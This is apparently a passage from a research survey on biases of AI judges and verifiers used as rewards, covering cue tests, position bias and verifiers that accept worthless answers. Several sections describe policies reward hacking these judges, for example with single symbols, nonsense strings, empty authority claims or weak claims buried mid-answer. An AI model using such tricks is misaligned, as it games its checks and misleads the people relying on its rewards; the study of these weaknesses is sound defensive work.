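The bias sensitivity rate also leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. With the Skywork V2 head built on Llama, cues turned 288 correct verdicts wrong and 243 wrong verdicts right. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, and the imbalance could be due to chance (p = 0.056). With the head built on the Llama base model, cues turned 639 correct verdicts wrong and 182 wrong verdicts right, and accuracy fell by 15 points. The first head's scores moved in both directions when answers were rewritten, while the second head's scores systematically favored the cues.

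### Judges that return only probabilities

A typed decision model takes material, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass. *Our Own Jev* (2026) explains that these probabilities can come from the model's logits or from a small added head. The format became popular in September 2026 with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. According to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Jev can choose among options, score on an ordered scale, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a community index of more than 170 such models.

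Some of these models are token-probability judges trained for the task. Tev1, for example, keeps its language model's vocabulary layer and outputs one letter. Others, such as Perplexity Decider, replace the text output with a decision head. A decision head resembles a scalar head, but the model reads both answers together, so it can have a position bias.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight typed decision models with seven written judges. Two of the written judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also tested in CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases. The other five are 2026 models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. All fifteen judged the same pairs under the same instruction to ignore the answers' order and length. The written judges gave a short explanation before their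 verdict.

The researchers ran nine of CALM's tests and added three. Two of the additions put padding and fake citations on the better answer, whereas CALM had put them on the worse one or left the placement open. A test that pads only the worse answer can expose a judge that favors padding, but a judge that penalizes padding would look robust, because it makes mistakes when the better answer is padded.

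### Subtracting chance

Some judges change their verdicts even when they get the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt two times and measured the excess:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repetition

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts on a repetition and 26 of 100 when a cue is present. The excess is 16 per 100. The researchers speak of a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 per 100. (One test deliberately breaks the better answer's reasoning, so the verdict should change, and there the excess counts the verdicts that wrongly stay the same.)

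The excess slightly understates the effect of a cue. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that the cue and chance both change ends up where it started. If the cue changes a share q of verdicts, chance changes a share r, and the two are independent, then

excess = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r − r = q(1 − 2r)

In the example r is 0.10, so an excess of 16 corresponds to a true effect of 20.

The correction can change a ranking. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) ran the same nine CALM tests on six written judges, including three diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing it token by token. On its robustness measure, DiffusionGemma came first with 87.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 last with 74.2%. But Haiku repeated only 80.7% of its verdicts when nothing had changed, compared with 96.9% for DiffusionGemma. The average excess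 is then about 6.5 per 100 for Haiku and 9.0 for DiffusionGemma, which reverses their order. Dividing by 1 − 2r gives roughly 10.6 and 9.6, so the cues probably affected the two judges about equally, and Haiku's low robustness comes mostly from inconsistency.

### The cues side by side

The table combines results from the two main studies. The first three columns of figures are bias sensitivity rates from JudgeBiasBench. The last two give the lowest and highest excess per 100 prompts among the eight typed models and the five written judges from 2026. The studies use different answer pairs and measures, so the percentages can't be compared with the excesses. A dash means the test doesn't apply or the study didn't include it.

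| Cue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, written | Qwen3-8B, written | Skywork V2 on Qwen3-8B, scalar | Typed models, excess | 2026 written judges, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length or padding, worse answer | 11.2% | 41.2% | 12.5% | 0–10 | 0–3 |
| Padding, better answer | – | – | – | 2–14 | 10–19 |
| Assertive tone, worse answer | 5.9% | 17.7% | 7.0% | – | – |
| Emotional tone | 5.5% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 24–39 | 29–38 |
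| Formatting, worse answer | 22.1% | 22.4% | 22.2% | – | – |
| Fake citation, worse answer | 3.1% | 12.9% | 3.5% | 8–18 | 9–32 |
| Fake citation, better answer | – | – | – | 8–38 | 26–35 |
| Claimed majority | 19.5% | 21.7% | – | 3–27 | 1–6 |
| Swapped order | 9.6% | 45.8% | – | 8–24 | 1–6 |

### Length: from reward to penalty

Older written judges tend to favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured them 9.9 points more. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured longer answers slightly less than people did.

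The written judges from 2026 have the opposite tendency. All five marked down the better answer when Lukassen and colleagues padded it, although the prompt told them to ignore length. Their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 94% to 75%. Among the typed models, only three showed a bias on this test, and median accuracy fell from 99% to 94%. GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding, so its accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was padded.

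It is debatable whether this reaction is a bias. The padding is deliberately redundant, so a reader could reasonably prefer an answer without it. But the competing answer was deliberately less clear and coherent, and the judges almost never chose it when the other answer had no padding. Several newer scalar heads also gave lower scores to padded answers in the audit by Fein and colleagues, so the reversal isn't specific to written judges.

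A low rate on length in JudgeBiasBench can mean either that the judge ignores length or that it penalizes padding. In both cases, the judge keeps its correct verdicts when the worse answer gets longer.

### Tone and citations: where the cue sits

Emotional tone is one of the weakest cues in JudgeBiasBench but the strongest in the CALM comparison, where it biases all fifteen judges. Much of the contradiction comes from where the cue is placed. JudgeBiasBench adds emotion to the worse answer, while Lukassen and colleagues test it on each answer in turn. The judges penalize emotional tone, so adding it to the worse answer changed almost nothing, but adding it to the better answer cut median accuracy from 99% to 42% for the typed models and from 97% to 30% for the 2026 written judges.

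Sad, angry and fearful versions did far more damage than cheerful ones. Part of the effect may come from judges correctly marking down worse answers. In this test both answers to a question reach the right result, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent, so an angry rewrite can remove its advantage. One such rewrite begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a judge could reasonably mark it down as unhelpful.

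When the researchers asked the typed models a separate question for each of six criteria, an emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning on accuracy by 0.25, nearly as much as on helpfulness (0.26). This happened even though the model that rewrote the answers had instructions to keep their conclusions unchanged. Splitting a judgment into criteria therefore didn't limit the effect of tone to the criteria where tone might matter.

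Fake citations follow the same pattern. They raised the median accuracy of the 2026 written judges from 67% to 89% when added to the worse answer, and lowered it to 31% when added to the better one. The typed models went from 66% to 81% and 41%, respectively. Both kinds of judge penalize the citations, which looks like good judgment when the citations are on the worse answer. Penalizing them may be the right response, since GPT-4 Turbo made them up and some are implausible, but only a test with real citations would show whether it is. Among the judges in this study, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded the fake citations.

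JudgeBiasBench's low rates for fake citations (3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5% for the Skywork head) may therefore come from judges penalizing citations as much as from judges ignoring them. If so, a policy trained against such a judge wouldn't learn to invent citations, but it might learn to leave out real ones.

The CALM comparison has no test of assertive tone. JudgeBiasBench makes the worse answer assertive and adds hedges to the better one, so judges could make fewer correct choices because they favor confidence or because they penalize hedging. The experiments on hedging and emphatic phrases described earlier suggest that the penalty for hedging has the larger effect, both for scalar heads and for judges that write their verdicts.

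### Formatting and false detail

Of the cues in JudgeBiasBench, formatting shows the smallest difference between good judges of the two kinds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-8B and both Skywork V2 heads lost 20% to 23% of their correct verdicts. Kimi-K2 and o4-mini did better, losing 12.2% and 13.7%, while the other five scalar heads lost 35% to 50%.

Some of this may come from rewrites that improved the answer. In the human check, the original preference still held in 14 of 16 formatting pairs, the lowest share in the check. The filter removed, for example, a pair in which the request for attractive formatting had turned a weak reply into a useful guide with headings, but it may have missed less obvious cases.

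The judges differ more in how well they resist invented detail. When specific figures and technical terms were added to the worse answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 1.7% of its correct verdicts and Kimi-K2 lost 1.4%. The scalar heads lost between 7.8% and 38.2%, and Auto-J lost 75.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the large general models have enough knowledge to detect that the detail is wrong. If so, their advantage comes from knowledge, and Auto-J's result shows that writing out a verdict doesn't automatically give a judge that advantage.

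### Position and claimed majorities

All eight typed models have a position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24 per 100. None of the written judges from 2026 reaches the threshold, but the two from 2024 had excesses of 21 (GPT-4o) and 37 (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Five of the typed models lean towards the second answer and three towards the first. This differs from the small models, which nearly always picked the first answer when forced to give a verdict in their first token.

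The low excess of one written judge, Qwen3.8-27B, depends heavily on subtracting chance. Swapping the answers changed 14.8% of its verdicts and 13.9% of those of Clef, a typed model built on it. But Clef always gives the same verdict to the same prompt, while Qwen changes about 9% of its verdicts when a prompt is repeated. Clef's excess is therefore 14 points and Qwen's is 6, or about 7 after the correction for double changes. Someone who ran each judge once would find them about equally unreliable when the order changes, although Qwen's changes would be partly due to chance.

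Position bias also persists in many other judges that write their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far their rate of choosing the first answer was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B, and was smaller for reasoning models and the strongest general models. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 18.9% of English comparisons, and whichever came second in 2.2%. The improvement in the CALM comparison therefore applies to recent, capable models, and a written verdict alone doesn't guarantee it.

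Claimed majorities produce the clearest contrast between a model and those built on it. The test adds a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people prefer the worse answer. This sentence changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, which are both built on Qwen3.8-27B. Five of the eight typed models showed a bias on this test, and none of the 2026 written judges did. As the claimed majority rose from 60% to 90%, the share of verdicts that stayed the same fell from 87% to 80% for the median typed model and from 93% to 89% for the median written judge.

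Earlier judges with written output were less resistant. In JudgeBiasBench, a claimed majority opinion overturned 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 22.6% of Kimi-K2's and 15.1% of DeepSeek-R1's.

The names of well-known models had a similar but smaller effect. When the prompt attributed the worse answer to a strong current model and the better one to an old, weak model, three typed models showed a bias, but no 2026 written judge did. Developers can remove both cues before judging, unless a policy writes such a claim into its answer.

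### Averaging over both orders

Lukassen and colleagues also tested the common remedy for position bias, asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities for each answer. They tried it with all eight typed models on 439 pairs. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only the largest gain, for Tev1, was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The gain is small because order decides the verdict only on some pairs, and on those pairs a single query is already right about half the time. Averaging improves on that only if the model's confidence is higher in the order that leads to the right answer. Tev1's verdict depended on the order in 25% of pairs, so an overall gain of 3.8 points means averaging picked the better answer in roughly 65% of those pairs instead of 50%.

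Querying a typed model a second time with the answers swapped doubles the cost, but this is a minor objection. The median 2026 written judge costs 37 times as much as the median typed model, mostly because it writes an explanation. Averaging the two results doesn't reduce bias from length, tone or citations, because these stay with the answer when the order changes.

### Identity notes and the value of a control

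Zhou and colleagues conclude that scalar heads are particularly vulnerable to gender and race biases. When the better answer opened with a statement of the writer's race, the seven scalar heads lost between 18.0% and 55.0% of their correct verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 12.7%.

This test can't separate prejudice from a penalty for irrelevant openings. An answer to a question about decimals that starts with "I am black" is odd whatever identity it names, and JudgeBiasBench has no version with a neutral identity. Lukassen and colleagues added one, a note saying that an assistant identifies as a software engineer, and found that notes about six minority or disadvantaged groups changed no more verdicts than this one did. Their study includes no scalar heads, and its notes come after the answers, so it doesn't refute the claim about scalar heads, but it does show that the claim lacks a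 neutral-identity control. Lukassen and colleagues also warn that their result isn't evidence of fairness, since identity usually appears in names, dialect or subject matter.

### Why different judges change on the same prompts

Typed and written judges differ less on average than their results on position and majorities suggest. Over all twelve tests, the median typed model had an excess of 11.5 per 100, the median 2026 written judge had 9.7, and GPT-4o, from 2024, had 8.7. The two kinds of judge also tend to make mistakes on the same prompts. When a typed model's verdict flipped on a prompt, a 2026 written judge's verdict also flipped in 27% of cases, compared with 10% on other prompts. Between two typed models, the figures were almost the same, at 26% and 10%. In a statistical model that separates the effects of the prompt, the judge and the type of cue, the prompts' effects on the two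 kinds of judge had a correlation of 0.95.

Close calls explain part of this, because when two answers are nearly equal, every judge has only a slight preference for a cue to overturn. The typed models' probabilities fit this explanation. Excluding the results for emotional tone and for citations on the better answer, cues flipped 30% of verdicts that a typed model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of probability halved the odds of a flip.

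The rewrites themselves may explain more. For emotional tone, the individual prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the written judges' flips, so some rewrites flipped nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. The rewrites that flipped nearly every verdict may have damaged the answer in a way any reader would notice. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human verdicts on the same pairs could show whether the judges share a bias or are all reacting correctly. Some of the judges are also related, since at least five of the typed models and one of the written judges come from the Qwen family.

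A probability helps identify the verdicts that most cues could overturn, and a user could send those to a second judge. It is less helpful for changes in tone. An emotional rewrite of the better answer flipped about half of the verdicts that typed models had given with more than 90% confidence, and a fake citation on the better answer flipped 14%. Better calibration wasn't associated with less bias.

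If the judge's probability serves as the reward, a cue can change the reward without flipping the verdict. On 19% to 24% of prompts, fake citations, claimed majorities, emotional tone or a swapped order moved the median typed model's probability by more than 0.10 but left its verdict unchanged. Flips were about as common. A policy can't control the order of the answers, but the shifts from the other three cues would raise or lower its reward.

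### What the CALM comparison leaves open

The figures for Qwen3.8-27B and its two descendants can't establish whether writing an explanation protects a judge against claimed majorities. The models share a base and received the same prompts, but developers fine-tuned the descendants to make decisions. The descendants also receive requests in a different form, write no explanation, and give their verdicts through a different output. Any of these differences could explain why they seem more swayed by claimed majorities, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge.

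A missing explanation is not enough to make a judge follow a claimed majority. The other typed models, Tev1, Solar Decide and D1, also write no explanation, and a claimed majority changed only 3 to 7 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance. A separate decision head isn't necessary for position bias, since Tev1 keeps its vocabulary layer and has the largest position bias of the eight judges. A cleaner experiment would ask Qwen3.8-27B for a bare letter, then for a letter after an explanation, before comparing it with a fine-tuned descendant.

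### Training each format against the cues

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges in both formats from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on data from the same source. This comes closer to isolating the effect of format than their comparison of existing judges. GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers that combined subtle errors with a prominent cue, such as a confident tone or a fake citation. A second check removed 11.9% of these answers.

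The written judge first imitated explanations by GPT-4o and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for right verdicts. The scalar head learned from several rejected answers at once, through the loss

−log [ e^(s(chosen)/τ) / (e^(s(chosen)/τ) + Σ e^(s(rejected)/τ)) ]

where s is the score, the sum runs over the ordinary rejected answer and those with cues, and τ is a constant. With a single rejected answer and τ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

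| Judge built on Qwen2.5-7B | Trained without cue examples | Trained with cue examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Scalar head | 30.4% | 12.2% |

These are bias sensitivity rates, again measured over twelve cues for the written judge and nine for the scalar head. That mismatch changes the untrained model's rate by about two points, so it can't explain the ten-point gap in the first column. Without cue examples, the written judge was more robust than the scalar head, but adding them nearly eliminated the difference. The examples also mattered far more than the choice of loss, since a scalar head with an ordinary pairwise loss reached 14.4% with them.

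Reasoning modestly reduced the written judge's bias. A version whose first stage taught it only to give a verdict ended at 14.3%. Versions that started from explanations by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended at 10.8% and 12.1%, but one that started from Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations ended at 14.1%, barely better than using no explanations. Across sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger written judges were less biased after this training, while scalar heads had similarly low rates at every size.

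Both trained judges were more accurate with the cues present than without them. The written judge went from 72.1% to 77.4% and the scalar head from 75.5% to 80.5%. A judge that ignored the cues would score about the same on both versions, which suggests that these judges learned more than to ignore them. In training, the tone, length and formatting cues were on the extra rejected answers, and the test also puts them on the worse answer, so a judge could do well by treating a confident tone or a citation as a sign of a bad answer. The filter that removed hard pairs after rewriting may explain some of the gain, but this test can't detect whether a judge now marks down good answers for their style.

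RM-Bench is a better check because its right and wrong answers use the elaborate style equally often. The cue examples raised the scalar head's score on it from 67.5% to 71.3%, which suggests a real improvement, but the written judge's score fell from 61.8% to 59.3%. Both judges lost about four points on JudgeBench.

### Long answers and buried errors

Length can affect even a judge with no preference for long answers, because long answers are harder to check. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 judges on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. The judges picked the best of four answers in most subjects and compared two in maths.

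Overall, the formats scored about the same. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a scalar head with 3 billion parameters, scored 74.9%, while the written judges GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.6% and 74.4%. On maths, the best written judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 90.2%, while the scalar heads scored between 65% and 79%. This fits the earlier evidence that working through a problem helps most when there is a solution to check. On the other subjects, a preference for length may have helped some judges, because the better answers were longer on average. In question answering, the better answers averaged 1,463 tokens and the worse ones 1,013.

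These scores come from written judges that saw all the candidates together. When the same models rated one answer at a time, GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 69.2% to 36.7%. The researchers attribute the drops to ties, which they counted as errors. A scalar head almost never produces a tie. Some fine-tuned written judges also failed to give valid verdicts. Selene, for example, gave none in 7.9% of cases when choosing among the answers and in 71.2% when rating them one at a time.

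To study length directly, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made a worse version of each answer by inserting false statements or harmful content, at different places in different answers, and a better version by inserting a true or harmless sentence at the same place, so the two versions differed only there. They tested one judge of each kind on 7,200 such pairs.

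GPT-4o, the written judge, became less accurate as answers grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those near the beginning or end. The scalar head, an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, was much less sensitive to length but detected errors near the end more readily than earlier ones. The researchers suspect that its training pairs differed mostly in their later parts. Another possible reason is that the score comes from the last token's hidden state, where recent text may weigh more.

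The comparison has only one model per format, so the result may reflect these two models rather than their formats. The amount of text each read at once may also have differed. If GPT-4o compared both versions in one prompt, as it did in the main test, it read up to 16,000 tokens, while the scalar head read at most 8,000. Still, the patterns suggest that a policy could earn undeserved rewards from a judge like GPT-4o by putting its weakest claims in the middle of a long answer, and from the scalar head by putting them at the start.

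Huang and colleagues also trained scalar heads and written judges on preference pairs from four ranges of length. The scalar heads did about equally well on long answers regardless of training length. The written judges did better when trained on longer answers, and their accuracy depended more on the base model, with Qwen well ahead of Llama. A developer who has only short preference pairs can therefore expect a scalar head to generalize to long answers better than a fine-tuned written judge.

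## Judges that check answers against a reference: when empty answers pass

When a question has a known answer, the judge has a narrower job than rating open-ended work such as an essay. It receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Its yes or no becomes the reward. Developers often call such a judge a verifier.

Fixed rules can miss correct answers because the same answer can be written in different ways. For example, 45° and π/4 are the same angle, and most formulas have several equivalent forms. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based checkers on maths answers. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and they missed more as the model writing the answers became stronger.

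Language models can recognise more of these forms, but they also accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies. In one of them, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a maths test and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods. They check each answer with rules first and pass only the rejected answers to the language model. This recovers many correct answers written in unusual forms. But the rules also reject every worthless answer, so the language model alone determines whether such an answer earns a reward.

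### Thirteen kinds of worthless answer

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on 471 maths problems by replacing the policy's answer with 13 kinds of text that solve nothing. Some were only punctuation or random characters. Others asserted that the answer was correct, were written as instructions to the grader, or wrapped a verdict in formatting code. The table gives the share of problems on which each verifier accepted these replacements.

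| Verifier | Writes reasoning first? | Average over 13 kinds | Worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5B | No | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify, 3B | No | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Yes | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B | Yes | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | Yes | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | Yes | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | Yes | 1.8% | 7.0% |
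| Qwen2.5-72B | Unclear | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Unclear | 12.0% | 37.8% |

Developers fine-tuned the first four models to verify answers, and the rest are general or maths models prompted to do the same. xVerify, a "discriminative" judge in Huang and colleagues' terms, outputs only a one-word verdict.

R1-Distill-Verifier is the researchers' fine-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its transcripts show it accepting worthless answers. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy had written a single symbol, such as an opening bracket. The verifier interpreted the symbol as a set containing 0.3, reasoned that such a set is equivalent to the number, and accepted the answer. In another case, the policy had written a long string of random characters. The verifier copied the string and labeled it equivalent to the reference without giving a reason.

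### The same verifiers as a source of reward

The verifiers differed just as clearly in training. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and regularly compared the verifier's rewards with those of an oracle, GPT-4o, on 1,000 training questions. With R1-Distill-Verifier, the two sets of rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the verifier's rewards surged and the oracle's fell steeply, because the policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long strings of nonsense. The rewards diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on a second maths dataset and about 200 on science questions.

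With the larger xVerify model, the gap between the verifier's reward and the oracle's stayed below 0.004. The published figures end at step 550, where the verifier's average reward was 0.5555 and the oracle's was 0.5527. This is a single run that continued for only about 100 steps after the point where the other verifier failed, but the gap showed no sign of growing.

### Does written reasoning make a verifier easier to fool?

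Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's robustness. A worthless answer can influence the reasoning a verifier writes before its verdict, and a verifier that gives its verdict directly writes no such reasoning. Training on only "correct" and "incorrect" labels may also teach a verifier to ignore irrelevant features.

Their own results weaken the first explanation, since they show that a reasoning verifier can be hard to fool. The DeepSeek-R1 models all reason at length before they decide, and their average acceptance rate for worthless answers falls from 12.3% with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.6% with 14 billion. Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better, at 1.2%, although its prompt asked only for a verdict in a box and it may have reasoned little. Size isn't enough to make a verifier hard to fool either, since the maths version of the same model accepted ten times as many worthless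 answers.

General-Verifier also fits this explanation poorly. It reasons first and accepted 28.5% of one kind of worthless answer, yet the policy trained with it on the second maths dataset scored 60.6% on maths tests, compared with 58.7% for the policy trained with the rule-based checker. The policy trained with R1-Distill-Verifier scored 55.5%.

xVerify and R1-Distill-Verifier also learned from different data. According to *xVerify* (2025), its training set contains answers from several models to difficult questions, which GPT-4o and human annotators labelled and checked over multiple rounds. R1-Distill-Verifier learned from about 20,000 of its base model's own rationales, on 1,000 questions, that had reached the same verdict as GPT-4o. Either the training data or the missing reasoning could explain why xVerify was so much harder to fool.

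The prompts for the fine-tuned verifiers included the question, while those for the untrained ones contained only the reference and the policy's answer. The rise from 12.3% for the base model to 18.8% for R1-Distill-Verifier may therefore come partly from the prompt.

### One-word verdicts can fail too

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a collapsed training run. The policy had learned to write a two-word phrase announcing that it would reason, then stop. On 5,000 new questions, it gave this response 94% of the time, and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 90% of all its responses.

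The researchers then tested ten such answers on two general and three maths datasets. The answers included punctuation marks, a blank space and opening phrases in several languages. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

Most of these judges did not reason, because the standard prompt allowed only YES or NO, without explanation. The exceptions are o1, which reasons before it answers, and General-Verifier, whose own prompt includes an instruction to reason and which had an acceptance rate of 9.7%. The highest acceptance rates in the study therefore came from judges that gave a direct verdict, so omitting the reasoning doesn't make a judge safe.

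Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of worthless answers in Huang and colleagues' study and 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues'. The studies used different worthless answers, and Huang and colleagues told the judge to reject nonsense, but whether the prompt includes the question probably matters most. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt, the model's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths (the GSM8K dataset), from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school competition problems (MATH), and from 54.0% to zero on olympiad-level problems (AIME). On one of the general datasets it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Developers can't always leave the question out, because for many general questions the judge needs to see it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

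### When the judge solves the problem itself

Zhao and colleagues also gave four judges a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and took a majority vote over five samples. The table shows how often each judge accepted the ten worthless answers. The last column averages all five datasets.

| Judge | Prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One word | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
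| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning and vote | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One word | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Reasoning and vote | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | One word | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reasoning and vote | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | One word | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | Reasoning and vote | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% | 69.4% |

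Reasoning with a vote lowered the overall rate for three of the four judges but more than tripled it for the smaller Qwen model. The design can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting, though the five votes probably rarely disagreed because the sampling temperature was low.

The three maths datasets get harder from left to right. With reasoning, all four judges accepted fewer worthless answers as the problems got harder. Without reasoning, the two Llama judges accepted slightly more on AIME than on GSM8K.

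Zhao and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would explain this. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and then compared the reference with its own solution instead of the answer it was supposed to check. If the answer is empty, the judge can use its own solution in its place. It would then accept the empty answer on easy problems, where its solution matches the reference, and usually reject it on hard ones, where its solution is often wrong. This would also explain the effect of removing the question, because the judge then has nothing to solve. The researchers didn't count how often this happened in the judges' transcripts.

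Solving the problem first helped the "depth" judge described earlier, which had to choose between two answers without a reference. A verifier already has the right answer, so writing its own solution adds little, and it may confuse that solution with the policy's.

### Repairing a verifier

Zhao and colleagues made judges reject worthless answers by retraining the judges on an existing set of 160,000 labelled answers plus 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions. The added sentences, all labelled as wrong, restate the task without solving anything. None of them was among the ten test answers.

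The repaired judge, built on Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the test answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier judge with the same base model, trained only on the original 160,000 examples, averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model. The added sentences mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 31.0% to 11.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and then to 2.9% with the added sentences.

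The repair barely reduced accuracy. The two fine-tuned judges agreed with human graders about equally well (Cohen's kappa was 0.90 for the repaired judge and 0.91 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both give one-word verdicts, so the result supports the idea that training on verdicts can teach robustness. It doesn't show that a reasoning verifier would benefit less from the same examples, because the researchers didn't train one.

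A separate check can also help. In *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital tasks, an agent in training learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to approve wrong actions. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of the actions.

Not all newer models have this weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 14 kinds of worthless answer, with reasoning mode off. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one single-symbol answer on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 kinds on more than 1.5% of problems. The prompts left out the question, so these rates might be higher with a fuller prompt.

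Text that fools yes/no judges can also mislead a judge that gives scores. Li, Wu and Liu found in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) that a 70-billion-parameter model rated far more bad answers at 4 or 5 out of 5 when they contained such text.

### Which weakness a policy finds

A verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to what will happen in training, because a policy can't learn to cause random errors but can learn to write a word that the verifier wrongly rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions at random, and a policy still reached 72.0% on a maths test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and the policy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

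It first has to write that word by chance. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two measurements, how often the untrained policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. They call the product exposure. With 256 samples per training step,

exposure = 256 × share of samples with the pattern × share of problems on which the judge accepts it

which is the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start.

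In one of their runs, the policy could exploit two patterns. It made an empty claim of authority in 2.16% of its samples, or 5.5 times per step, and the judge accepted such claims on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 3.4. It wrote an empty explanation in 0.39% of its samples, or once per step, and the judge accepted it on 90% of problems, for an exposure of 0.9. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 50, as exposure predicted. An audit of the judge alone would have ranked the empty explanation as the greater danger, because the judge accepted it more often.

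The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to sometimes produce each of the 14 patterns, in amounts that varied between runs. Three control runs had no patterns added. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when its share of accepted wrong answers rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests, which happened in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in 6 and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in 2.

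Acceptance rates still help predict whether a pattern will be exploited at all. Lyu and colleagues found that acceptance alone predicted this with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. No run with xVerify led to exploitation, since xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems.

Exposure also helps explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments never exploited the untrained DeepSeek model in training, even though that model accepted many worthless answers. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies were too weak to find the loopholes. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned verifier accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while its base model accepted them on only 13% and 37%. When the same starting policies were trained on hard problems, they exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the base model in one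 of three. The fine-tuned verifier was still more accurate than the base model on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

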